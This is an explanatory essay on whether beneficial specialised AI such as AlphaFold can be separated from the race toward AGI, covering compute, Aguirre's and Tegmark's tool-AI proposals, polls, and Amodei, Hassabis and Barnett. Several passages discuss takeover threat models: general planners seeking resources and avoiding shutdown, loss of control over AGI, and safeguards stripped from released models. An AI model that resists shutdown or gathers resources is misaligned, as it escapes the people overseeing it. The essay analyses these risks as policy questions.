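# Separating targeted beneficial AI from the race for general capability

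## What separates specialised AI from general AI

Engineers can build artificial intelligence (AI) for one job or for many, and a government that wants to benefit from it has to decide which kind to back. For example, a health ministry that wants new medicines can pay a research group to train a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the molecules that most drugs act on. Alternatively, it can wait for the next general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, and hope that it is also good at finding drugs.

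These options have different side effects. A protein model produces protein structures and little else, while chatbot models improve at many things together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, new reasoning techniques have raised these models' performance in mathematics, coding and science, and systems that write working code also help people create malware. Some people would therefore like the medicines, better weather forecasts and conservation tools without the contest to build more capable general models. Whether policy can achieve this depends on what exactly needs to be separated.

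### Specialised, general-purpose and hybrid systems

A *specialised system*, also called narrow AI, is an AI system trained for a single kind of task or data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the usual example. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that calls for a halt to smarter-than-human general AI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre adds a practical test: a narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task, and its range is predictable even where its results are not. For example, a chess program may find a move that surprises every grandmaster, but it can only play chess.

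A *general-purpose model* learns from broad data and can then do many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. The large language models behind chatbots, such as GPT-5, are a familiar example. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the method of training. For a specialised system, developers typically collect examples with known right answers (this borrower repaid the loan, that one did not) and train the system to reproduce those answers. For a language model, they hide words in a huge amount of text and train the model to fill in the gaps. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the answers. To guess the missing word in almost any sentence, a model has to form some internal representation of how words relate, which it can also use for tasks its developers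 never had in mind.

A *hybrid system* serves one use but runs on a general-purpose model. A diagnostic assistant is a hybrid if its maker built it by further training a language model on many radiological images. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 analysis from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, describes a more unusual hybrid, a version of Meta's LLaMA language model trained further on protein questions so that users could request a protein design in plain words. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose after such training because the narrow use still depends on the model's broad underlying representation.

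The line between specialised and general AI is blurry, and not only for hybrids. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow, but the *International AI Safety Report* puts its successor, AlphaFold 3, in the same table of general-purpose AI as chatbots and video generators. The report includes it because scientists can adapt models of this type to many other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. Both usages are defensible, because "many tasks" can mean many tasks within biology or across all of human thought. Aguirre's is more useful to anyone worried about a race towards general capability, because AlphaFold 3's versatility is limited to molecules.

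It may be better to treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. A system at the top level could carry out all human cognitive tasks.

That top level is close to what most people mean by *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks. *Superintelligence* would far exceed human ability. Definitions vary a good deal. Aguirre defines "full" AGI more strictly than most, requiring the ability of top experts in essentially every cognitive field, which no single human has, and autonomy, meaning that the system can act with little oversight. On either definition, general-purpose models are already progressing towards AGI. Doubling a language model's capability may well bring it closer to AGI, unlike doubling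 the accuracy of a weather model.

People also confuse generality with frontier status. The *frontier* consists of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality, the range of tasks a model performs, from frontier status, how capable it is compared with its contemporaries. A small language model that runs on a laptop, for example, is general-purpose but far from the frontier. A policy aimed at the race therefore doesn't have to cover every general-purpose model, which leaves policymakers more options than a choice between "narrow" and "general" would suggest.

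### Training compute

Much of the argument about the frontier runs on one number. *Training compute* is the count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. For language-type models a rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one).

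Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4 more.

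The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked case, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

For models that use only part of their network for each token, the rule should be adjusted to count only the active parameters. For models of unusual design, estimators often use the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak actually reached, typically 30 to 50% in a large run.

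Specialised biology models are small by this measure. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, covers 1,196 models. Only a few have compute estimates, which range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest used about a hundred times less compute than frontier training runs. The largest training run with a public Epoch AI estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the biggest models of 2026.

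The gap in compute is probably widening too. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In a separate analysis, it estimates recent growth at about 3.7-fold a year for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and about 2.2-fold for specialised protein models like AlphaFold. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 7.4.

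Specialised AI can cost far less to develop than general AI. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a blog post by couteiral, estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 50,000 hours on a single type of Nvidia chip, or some $80,000. The *International AI Safety Report* says that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the larger one includes data and specialised labour, while the smaller one covers only computing time. It leaves out salaries and the decades of laboratory work behind the roughly 140,000 known protein structures that AlphaFold could learn from. But even if AlphaFold 2 had cost a hundred times the estimate, the total would be $8 million.

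Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and it is becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer when someone uses them. Training compute does not include the computing done at the time of use.

### The capability race

The *capability race* is the competition among companies or states to build the most capable general-purpose models first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American or American-owned. The rivalry between states is mainly between the United States and China.

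Aguirre argues that general models appeal to companies because a company with one can try every market at once instead of having to pick. AGI raises the stakes further, since it could replace workers outright, and labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Success along the way brings a company investment and talent, which help it build the next model. A company that slows down alone loses these to its rivals, and the frontier still advances. It can therefore reason that slowing down would hurt it badly and make the world only slightly safer.

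States fear that whoever reaches AGI first might gain a military advantage that others could never make up. Aguirre points to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress and recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. He found surprisingly little justification for this recommendation in the commission's report.

Aguirre is a committed opponent of the race, and some of what he reports about motives comes from private conversations, so his account should be treated with some caution. The *International AI Safety Report* is more guarded, saying only that the pace of development can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management. Still, the race resembles other arms races in that every party might prefer a world in which all of them slow down, yet each has reason to continue while the others do. Aguirre thinks the racers are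 mistaken about what they would gain, because whoever built an AGI would not keep control of it. He may be right, but fear of falling behind can drive spending whether or not it is well founded.

Specialised systems offer no prize on that scale. Nobody expects the owner of the best protein model to take over the labour market.

### Three senses of "separable"

When someone claims that beneficial AI is separable from this race, the claim could be technical, legal or economic.

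Evidence from single tasks is encouraging about whether specialised systems can deliver the benefits people want. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review of AI in biology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, concludes that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models (broad models that others adapt) on specific tasks, citing a benchmarking study of DNA models as an example. Those foundation models were trained on biological data, though, so the finding is little evidence of how specialised tools compare with frontier language models. Delivering a benefit also takes more than one task. Turning a predicted protein structure into an available medicine requires reading, planning, experiments and trials, and general models might help with several of those.

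A legal rule can sometimes clearly distinguish specialised AI from general AI. For example, the European Commission would not count a model that only simulates weather as general-purpose, even if it used ten times the training compute at which the Commission normally starts to apply that label. Other cases are harder, and Wang and colleagues warn that the properties regulators can measure most easily, such as compute and model size, are often poor proxies for the harm a model might do.

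Evidence is mixed on the economic question of whether work on one kind of AI advances the other. Many protein and DNA models use the transformer, the same network design as the leading language models. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis noted that the top industry laboratories in protein modelling, such as Meta and Google DeepMind, regularly trained models for other purposes with ten or a hundred times the resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) expects that AI agents, meaning general systems that carry out multi-step work autonomously, may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole research workflow. If so, improvements in specialised tools would also make the frontier agents that use them more useful.

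General AI also influences the development of specialised AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, observes that narrow tools used to be so expensive to build that only well-resourced organisations with a clearly defined problem could have them, and that general-purpose models have removed much of that barrier. A public body that once would have commissioned a specialised system may now find it cheaper to adapt a general one.

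Epoch AI's 2026 survey found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models. About one in five models in its database builds on an existing model, by far the most common being ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences and is not a chatbot. Epoch AI also judges that biology models are limited more by a lack of good data than by a lack of compute, though couteiral doubts this, given how much money the leading groups could spend on gathering data. If Epoch AI is right, much specialised work on biology models could continue without frontier-scale compute or help from the companies racing for general capability.

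A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose specialised tools work as well as their supporters hope and a law can identify them reliably, but the revenue and trained engineers they produce flow into frontier development. Exempting specialised work would then preserve its benefits but make the law less effective at slowing frontier development. If the tools work and the money doesn't reach frontier development, but the law cannot reliably distinguish specialised from general systems, a company could present a frontier model as a medical assistant, or a regulator could end up restricting harmless protein models. If the law is clear and the money stays out of frontier development, but the specialised tools aren't good enough, the government would get its slowdown but medicines would arrive later.

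The answers differ most for hybrids. Much of the diagnostic assistant's usefulness comes from the language model inside it. A rule based on uses might exempt the assistant, while a rule based on the underlying model would cover it, and each hospital that subscribes may be sending money to a frontier developer. But if frontier development halted, the assistant could keep running on its current model, and the hospital would lose only what a more capable successor might have added.

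## The case for stopping general AI and keeping specialised tools

Many people who want to halt the race are enthusiastic about AI. They want more systems such as AlphaFold and no AGI, at least until someone knows how to control it. The best-organised supporters of this view are at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, as president and Aguirre as executive director. The institute requested a six-month pause in 2023 and by 2025 was demanding a prohibition with no end date.

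### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market, though critics sometimes assumed the request was broader than it was.

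More than 30,000 people signed the open letter calling for a pause, as Aguirre (2024) recalled in *The Pause Letter*, but the laboratories kept going. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". An open letter could not change that, but a law might.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

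Under these conditions, even a company that had privately solved the control problem would need the agreement of both most scientists and the public. The signatories did not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

In one respect, though, the statement is narrower than the letter. The letter would have stopped laboratories from training the next model after GPT-4. The statement covers only superintelligence, so it would not restrict today's chatbots or, arguably, an AGI that only matched people.

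The signatories don't all have the same reasons. In the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and recommends controllable tools instead. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Harari's position depends on tools being good enough to use instead of superintelligence. Bengio and Russell could sign even if they thought tools were a poor substitute, as long as they considered superintelligence too dangerous to build yet.

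### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* makes the case in the most detail. It starts from three properties that an AI system can have to varying degrees. Autonomy is how independently it acts, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can take on, and intelligence is how well it performs them. Aguirre thinks the gravest danger arises when one system is high in all three, and he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" to make the point.

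| High in | Aguirre's example | Treatment he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | Ordinary liability, easy to qualify for |
| Generality | A small language model | Ordinary liability, easy to qualify for |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Ordinary liability, easy to qualify for |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car | Existing regulation, no extra liability |
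| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Lower liability than for AGI |
| Generality and intelligence | A passive system that answers questions but barely acts | Lower liability than for AGI |
| All three | Full AGI | Strict liability, and no development without guarantees of control |

When one of the three properties is missing, people keep some control over the system. A self-driving car cannot do financial work, and a passive system needs a person to act on its answers. A system with all three could do the work of a skilled employee, or of a whole company, without people. Aguirre argues that this combination makes humans effective, and that machines with more of it would end up in charge.

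Aguirre doubts that each generation of AI could keep the next one loyal. Suppose a first-grader grows fond of a fern and looks after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but nobody would expect General Motors to end up serving the fern. Aguirre also objects to an obedient AGI, because its owners could gain enormous power and rival states might go to war over it.

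A related argument is that specialised tools are less likely to gather resources or avoid being switched off. A capable general planner has reason to do both, because they help with almost any goal. AlphaFold doesn't need a picture of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for making such a plan. The argument is convincing for AlphaFold but less so for a collection of specialised tools directed by a language model, which does have a broad picture of the world. Someone could also train a narrow military system to protect itself.

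Aguirre compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but manageable, unlike a pet tiger. He would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system, even if it were narrow and passive.

### What Aguirre would close, and what he would build

Aguirre's "gates" are the thresholds to full AGI and to superintelligence. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence outright. The United States and China would each have to decide that building it was against their own interests, and then make an agreement that each could verify. General systems below that level already exist and come in too many varieties for a simple prohibition, so he would manage them instead. He proposes four measures:

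1. Developers would measure and report the computation they use to train and run large models.
2. Governments would cap both amounts, partly through security features in the specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make.
3. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove them at fault.
4. Regulators would license systems in tiers, from simple notification for the weakest to numerical safety guarantees, before development begins, for the strongest.

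The liability rule is the main way of steering companies towards tools. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Keep The Future Human's appendix on liability says executives of companies without such an exemption could face personal penalties for gross negligence, and criminal ones in the worst cases. Aguirre also likes liability because it could take effect soon. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

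He would instead build "Tool AI", which includes both specialised systems and general-purpose models of roughly human ability, provided that people stay in control of them. His plan would probably still allow the diagnostic assistant that runs on a language model, and most of today's chatbots. He also suggests intermediate designs, such as a model that uses half its computing power for general training and the other half for becoming superhuman at a few tasks.

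Aguirre thinks control requires a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to trust it, as aircraft engineers already provide. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a system has properties such as always letting a person shut it down. Today such proofs work for short programs and simple properties, so for large models this is still mostly an aspiration. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he proposes that the US government fund this research in an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI, along with chip security, verifiably secure software and the use of AI in science.

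### Why supporters think little would be lost

Aguirre believes that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. Some of the most capable systems are already narrow and need little compute to train; he estimates that AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. He points out that physicists and biologists already exist, so it would be enough to give them better instruments. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without any larger models.

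Webb's figure is an opinion that Aguirre repeats without analysis, and it counts in favour of existing general models. The historical argument for specialisation is somewhat stronger. Specialised machines such as cars and aeroplanes have transformed daily life, even though neither can do the other's job. But this shows only that specialised technology can achieve a lot. A superintelligence that people could trust would presumably achieve more, and one such system might cost less than building thousands of separate tools.

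Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI, and he calls the delay "a real cost". But he argues that waiting is reversible. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools cannot, humanity can build it later, once it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. There may be no second attempt if humanity builds an uncontrollable AGI first. This argument is weaker for people who are already seriously ill, because they may not live long enough to benefit.

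Tegmark makes a similar case more simply. At a conference in November 2024, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *'Team Human' vs. AI*, 2024). In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay from the previous month, he defines tool AI as any AI that stays under human control and helps people achieve particular goals. His examples include new medicines, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and education that adapts to each student.

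That definition allows a tool to be general, as long as its maker can show that people control it. Tegmark would let companies sell any tool that met national safety standards, and he has drug and aviation law in mind. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and he thinks AGI developers should have to provide a figure of that kind too. Until they did, they couldn't sell AGI, just as companies can't sell an unapproved drug. He would also bar them from developing it, because the possible harm is so great.

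Tegmark wrote the essay to oppose the idea that democracies should race to build AGI before China does. He calls this a "suicide race", because if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose when either one builds it. Each government would therefore have a selfish reason to restrain its own companies, whatever the other did. This argument resolves the arms-race problem only if both governments share his pessimism about control. A government that thought it had even a fair chance of controlling AGI might still prefer to build it first.

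### The argument in premises

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

- **Benefits:** specialised or otherwise controllable tools can deliver most of what people want from AI.
- **Risks:** the gravest dangers come from systems that combine generality, autonomy and high intelligence.
- **Conclusion:** a ban on those systems would remove the gravest dangers and give up little.

People who expect general models to find cures sooner dispute the premise about benefits. Medicine is the most important test of that premise, and weather and ecological forecasting are others. Biosecurity researchers dispute the premise about risks when they warn that a narrow protein-design tool could help someone design a toxin.

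Someone can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The ban has to cover the dangerous systems and leave out the useful ones, which is doubtful if lawmakers cannot write a definition that separates them. It also has to remain effective, which is harder if specialised work supplies the race with money and skills. Some people dispute the words "give up little" because they count the patients who would die during a delay. Those who would rather slow or steer AI often share the worry about AGI but think a milder policy would deal with it while giving up less.

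### What the public wants

Opinion polls matter more here than in most policy debates because the October 2025 statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban. Americans seem to distinguish between uses of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, respondents were more open to AI for heavy data analysis than for personal matters such as religion or matchmaking (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025). 74% wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66% in developing new medicines. But these figures include people who wanted AI to play only a small role. The question was also about uses of AI rather than types of system, so a respondent who wanted AI to develop medicines could have been picturing AlphaFold or ChatGPT.

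The Future of Life Institute released its own poll alongside the statement. The poll, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. When asked how its development should proceed, 30% said it never should, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

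Those two groups make up the 64% that the institute cites. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives the equivalent figures as 17% and 40% for "expert-level AI", which would work autonomously and match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks.

The description may have encouraged caution by telling respondents that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Tegmark also overstated the result when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but 16% were content with either that or normal business development, and a similar share had no clear position.

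In the same poll, 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 67% considered solving the major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI. So the poll is poor evidence that people think specialised tools are enough. Many seem to want the benefits of general AI and to be willing to wait for them.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The pollsters asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

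In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with statements like this when they aren't offered an alternative. Even so, the answers are compatible, since voters seem to want proof of control before companies go further, and most would rather get it through binding standards than through something called a ban. Russell's description of the October statement may therefore be closer to public opinion than the word "prohibition" in its text.

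Polls from later in 2026 are consistent with this. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. The figure in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) comes from an AP-NORC poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. All of these surveys are American, and the prohibition Aguirre has in mind would also need China's participation.

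### Tools that turn into agents

Critics doubt that a ban could hold even with public support, because people would develop the permitted tools into agents. A reader of Tegmark's essay objected that a harmless superassistant is "one query away from outputting world-ending code". The AI Policy Institute cites an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Companies also face commercial pressure to make tools more independent.

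Aguirre largely agrees with the diagnosis. He writes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. The law would provide a second safeguard. A company that turned its tool into a powerful agent would lose its protection from strict liability, and the computing caps would limit how capable the agent could become.

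Tegmark replies that sensible standards would ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. Companies would have to show that a product was controllable before releasing it, so regulators wouldn't need to foresee every way a tool might go wrong. Another reader complained that this makes "tool AI" a new name for safe AI, with no instructions for building it. That is true, but drug law also keeps drugs off the market until they are shown to be safe, without explaining how to make them so.

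A system can change after it has passed the test, which is the harder problem. Aguirre notes that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers", software that lets a model take actions and feeds the results back to it. If a company publishes the model itself, users can usually remove the safeguards too, which is why he wants strict limits on what companies may release. His reply is therefore strongest for systems like AlphaFold, since no wrapper would enable a protein model to plan strategy. It is weakest for the capable but passive general models he would also permit, because they lack only autonomy, the easiest of the three properties to add.

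## The case that the largest benefits need general AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the greatest benefits of AI to come from systems that are general, autonomous and highly intelligent, which is the combination Aguirre most wants to prevent.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that general AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He admits that the forecast is a guess, and his company sells general-purpose models. In 2026 he also called for slower frontier development, which shows that someone can expect enormous benefits from general AI without wanting it as fast as possible.

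### A virtual biologist

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, directing laboratory equipment through a computer. As he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), its developers could run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

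Amodei describes powerful AI as a virtual biologist that would choose experiments, have robots or people carry them out, and invent new ways of measuring things. It would therefore produce better data as well as analyse it. Many biologists have doubted that AI could transform their field, saying that it can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve what they have, but Amodei thinks they misjudge what AI would be doing.

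His numbers rest on his estimate that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. They are usually tools or techniques that others can use, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten a year, they would make 50 to 100 discoveries in 5 to 10 years, about as many as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years.

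Amodei bases the tenfold estimate partly on the observation that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often cheap, or afterthoughts, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of a model could pursue them at the same time.

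This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets the funding and students to make another. CRISPR's potential is also much easier to see in hindsight, and Amodei doesn't count the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. Still, if even part of that 25-year delay happened because nobody made the connection, a system that knew the whole literature might have shortened it.

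### Amodei's limits on speed

Amodei doesn't expect intelligence to remove every obstacle. He borrows an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, a world with abundant intelligence would run short of other things:

- **Time in the physical world:** cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and experiments on animals take months.
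- **Data:** biologists have plenty of measurements but few that clearly isolate a single effect.
- **Complexity:** some systems are so tangled or chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power improves predictions only slightly.
- **Human constraints:** these include regulation, clinical trials and people's reluctance to accept treatments.
- **Physical laws:** no amount of intelligence can change them.

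He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal experiments. But the limits make him very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment several times, and each round takes a while. If trials and poor data slow AI more than he expects, his estimate of 5 to 10 years will be too short.

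### AlphaFold and AGI as one programme

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and is also trying to build AGI. He sees both as ways to use AI to understand the world. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, he describes how one project led to another.

The game of Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and an average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. No computer could check them all. AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those, and AlphaFold applied a similar idea to proteins. AlphaFold 3 extended this work from the shapes of single proteins to the interactions between pairs of molecules. Hassabis hopes that his researchers will next model a chain of interactions, and then a simple cell such as yeast. Scientists could experiment on a virtual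 cell far faster than on a real one, then confirm the results in the laboratory.

Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before applying today's techniques to it: a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. He says many problems qualify, and lists fusion, weather and materials design among those his teams work on.

However, somebody first has to identify the problem and its objective. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and he doesn't think current systems can do it. As a test, he suggests training a model only on material from before 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He has no doubt that foundation models will be the backbone of any AGI, though he thinks they may need a few more breakthroughs first.

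So Hassabis gives a reason to want AGI eventually, but for the next decade or so he expects AI to be a tool. Human experts would supply the hypotheses, and AI might make those experts 10 or 100 times more efficient. These expectations are compatible with stopping short of AGI, and Aguirre could welcome nearly all of what they describe.

### Barnett on usefulness and danger

Matthew Barnett, who wants to accelerate AI, thinks developers couldn't build the more useful system without the danger. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that almost every account of how AI might wipe out humanity assumes that the AI is extraordinarily capable. He argues that an AI that could invent molecular machines to kill everyone could just as easily use such machines to cure ageing.

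In the comments, a reader called titotal asked how fast Barnett thought AI should progress. Another reader, Guy Raveh, replied that society could speed up some kinds of AI and slow down others. He thought most scientific advances from AI so far had come from biological systems like AlphaFold, which differ from the large language models that worry people.

Barnett answered Raveh about seven weeks later. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He writes that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. By the same logic, better medical AI alone wouldn't cure cancer. General agents could help discover a treatment, manufacture it and deliver it to patients, but he concludes that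 the same range of abilities that makes them useful also makes them risky, because they could do a great deal of harm.

The MRI example supports a narrower claim than Barnett needs, because nobody proposes that specialised AI should work alone. If governments allowed only specialised tools, people would still build factories and run hospitals, as they did when they developed MRI. Even with general agents, progress would have to wait until somebody built the helium plants. Progress with specialised tools would probably be slower, but it would continue.

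Barnett is more persuasive about the link between usefulness and danger, though calling the two "intrinsically linked" overstates it. A more capable system can do more good and more harm, but the likelihood of harm also depends on its goals and on what people let it control. A commenter called "Aaron." objected that curing ageing is a narrow goal, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any sufficiently large one. If he is right, making a system more capable doesn't raise the chances of a cure and a catastrophe equally. Developers can also withhold autonomy, as Aguirre suggests, since a model can prove a theorem without being able to order laboratory supplies.

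Barnett's claim that the largest benefits can't be separated from general AI doesn't by itself justify accelerating AI. Someone who accepts the claim but thinks humans would probably lose control of general agents has a stronger reason to ban them, because no safe version is available. Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that delay would hardly reduce the risk but would lead to many deaths.

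### General models in mathematics

Raveh wrote his comment in February 2026. By the end of that year, it was much harder to argue that AI's scientific advances came mostly from specialised systems.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Suppose someone places n points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better:

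n^(1 + C/log log n)

Here C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that it would do so for any arrangement. The model proved him wrong by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least this many pairs:

n^(1 + δ)

The number δ is positive and does not depend on n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

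Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these systems well, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, no one had successfully applied ideas from that field to this problem. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems.

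This result is relevant to Amodei's argument mainly because the model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Amodei thinks someone who can connect distant pieces of knowledge could make hundreds of biological discoveries, and here a general model made that kind of connection. But it did so in geometry, and OpenAI's suggestion that the same abilities will be useful in medicine is still a prediction.

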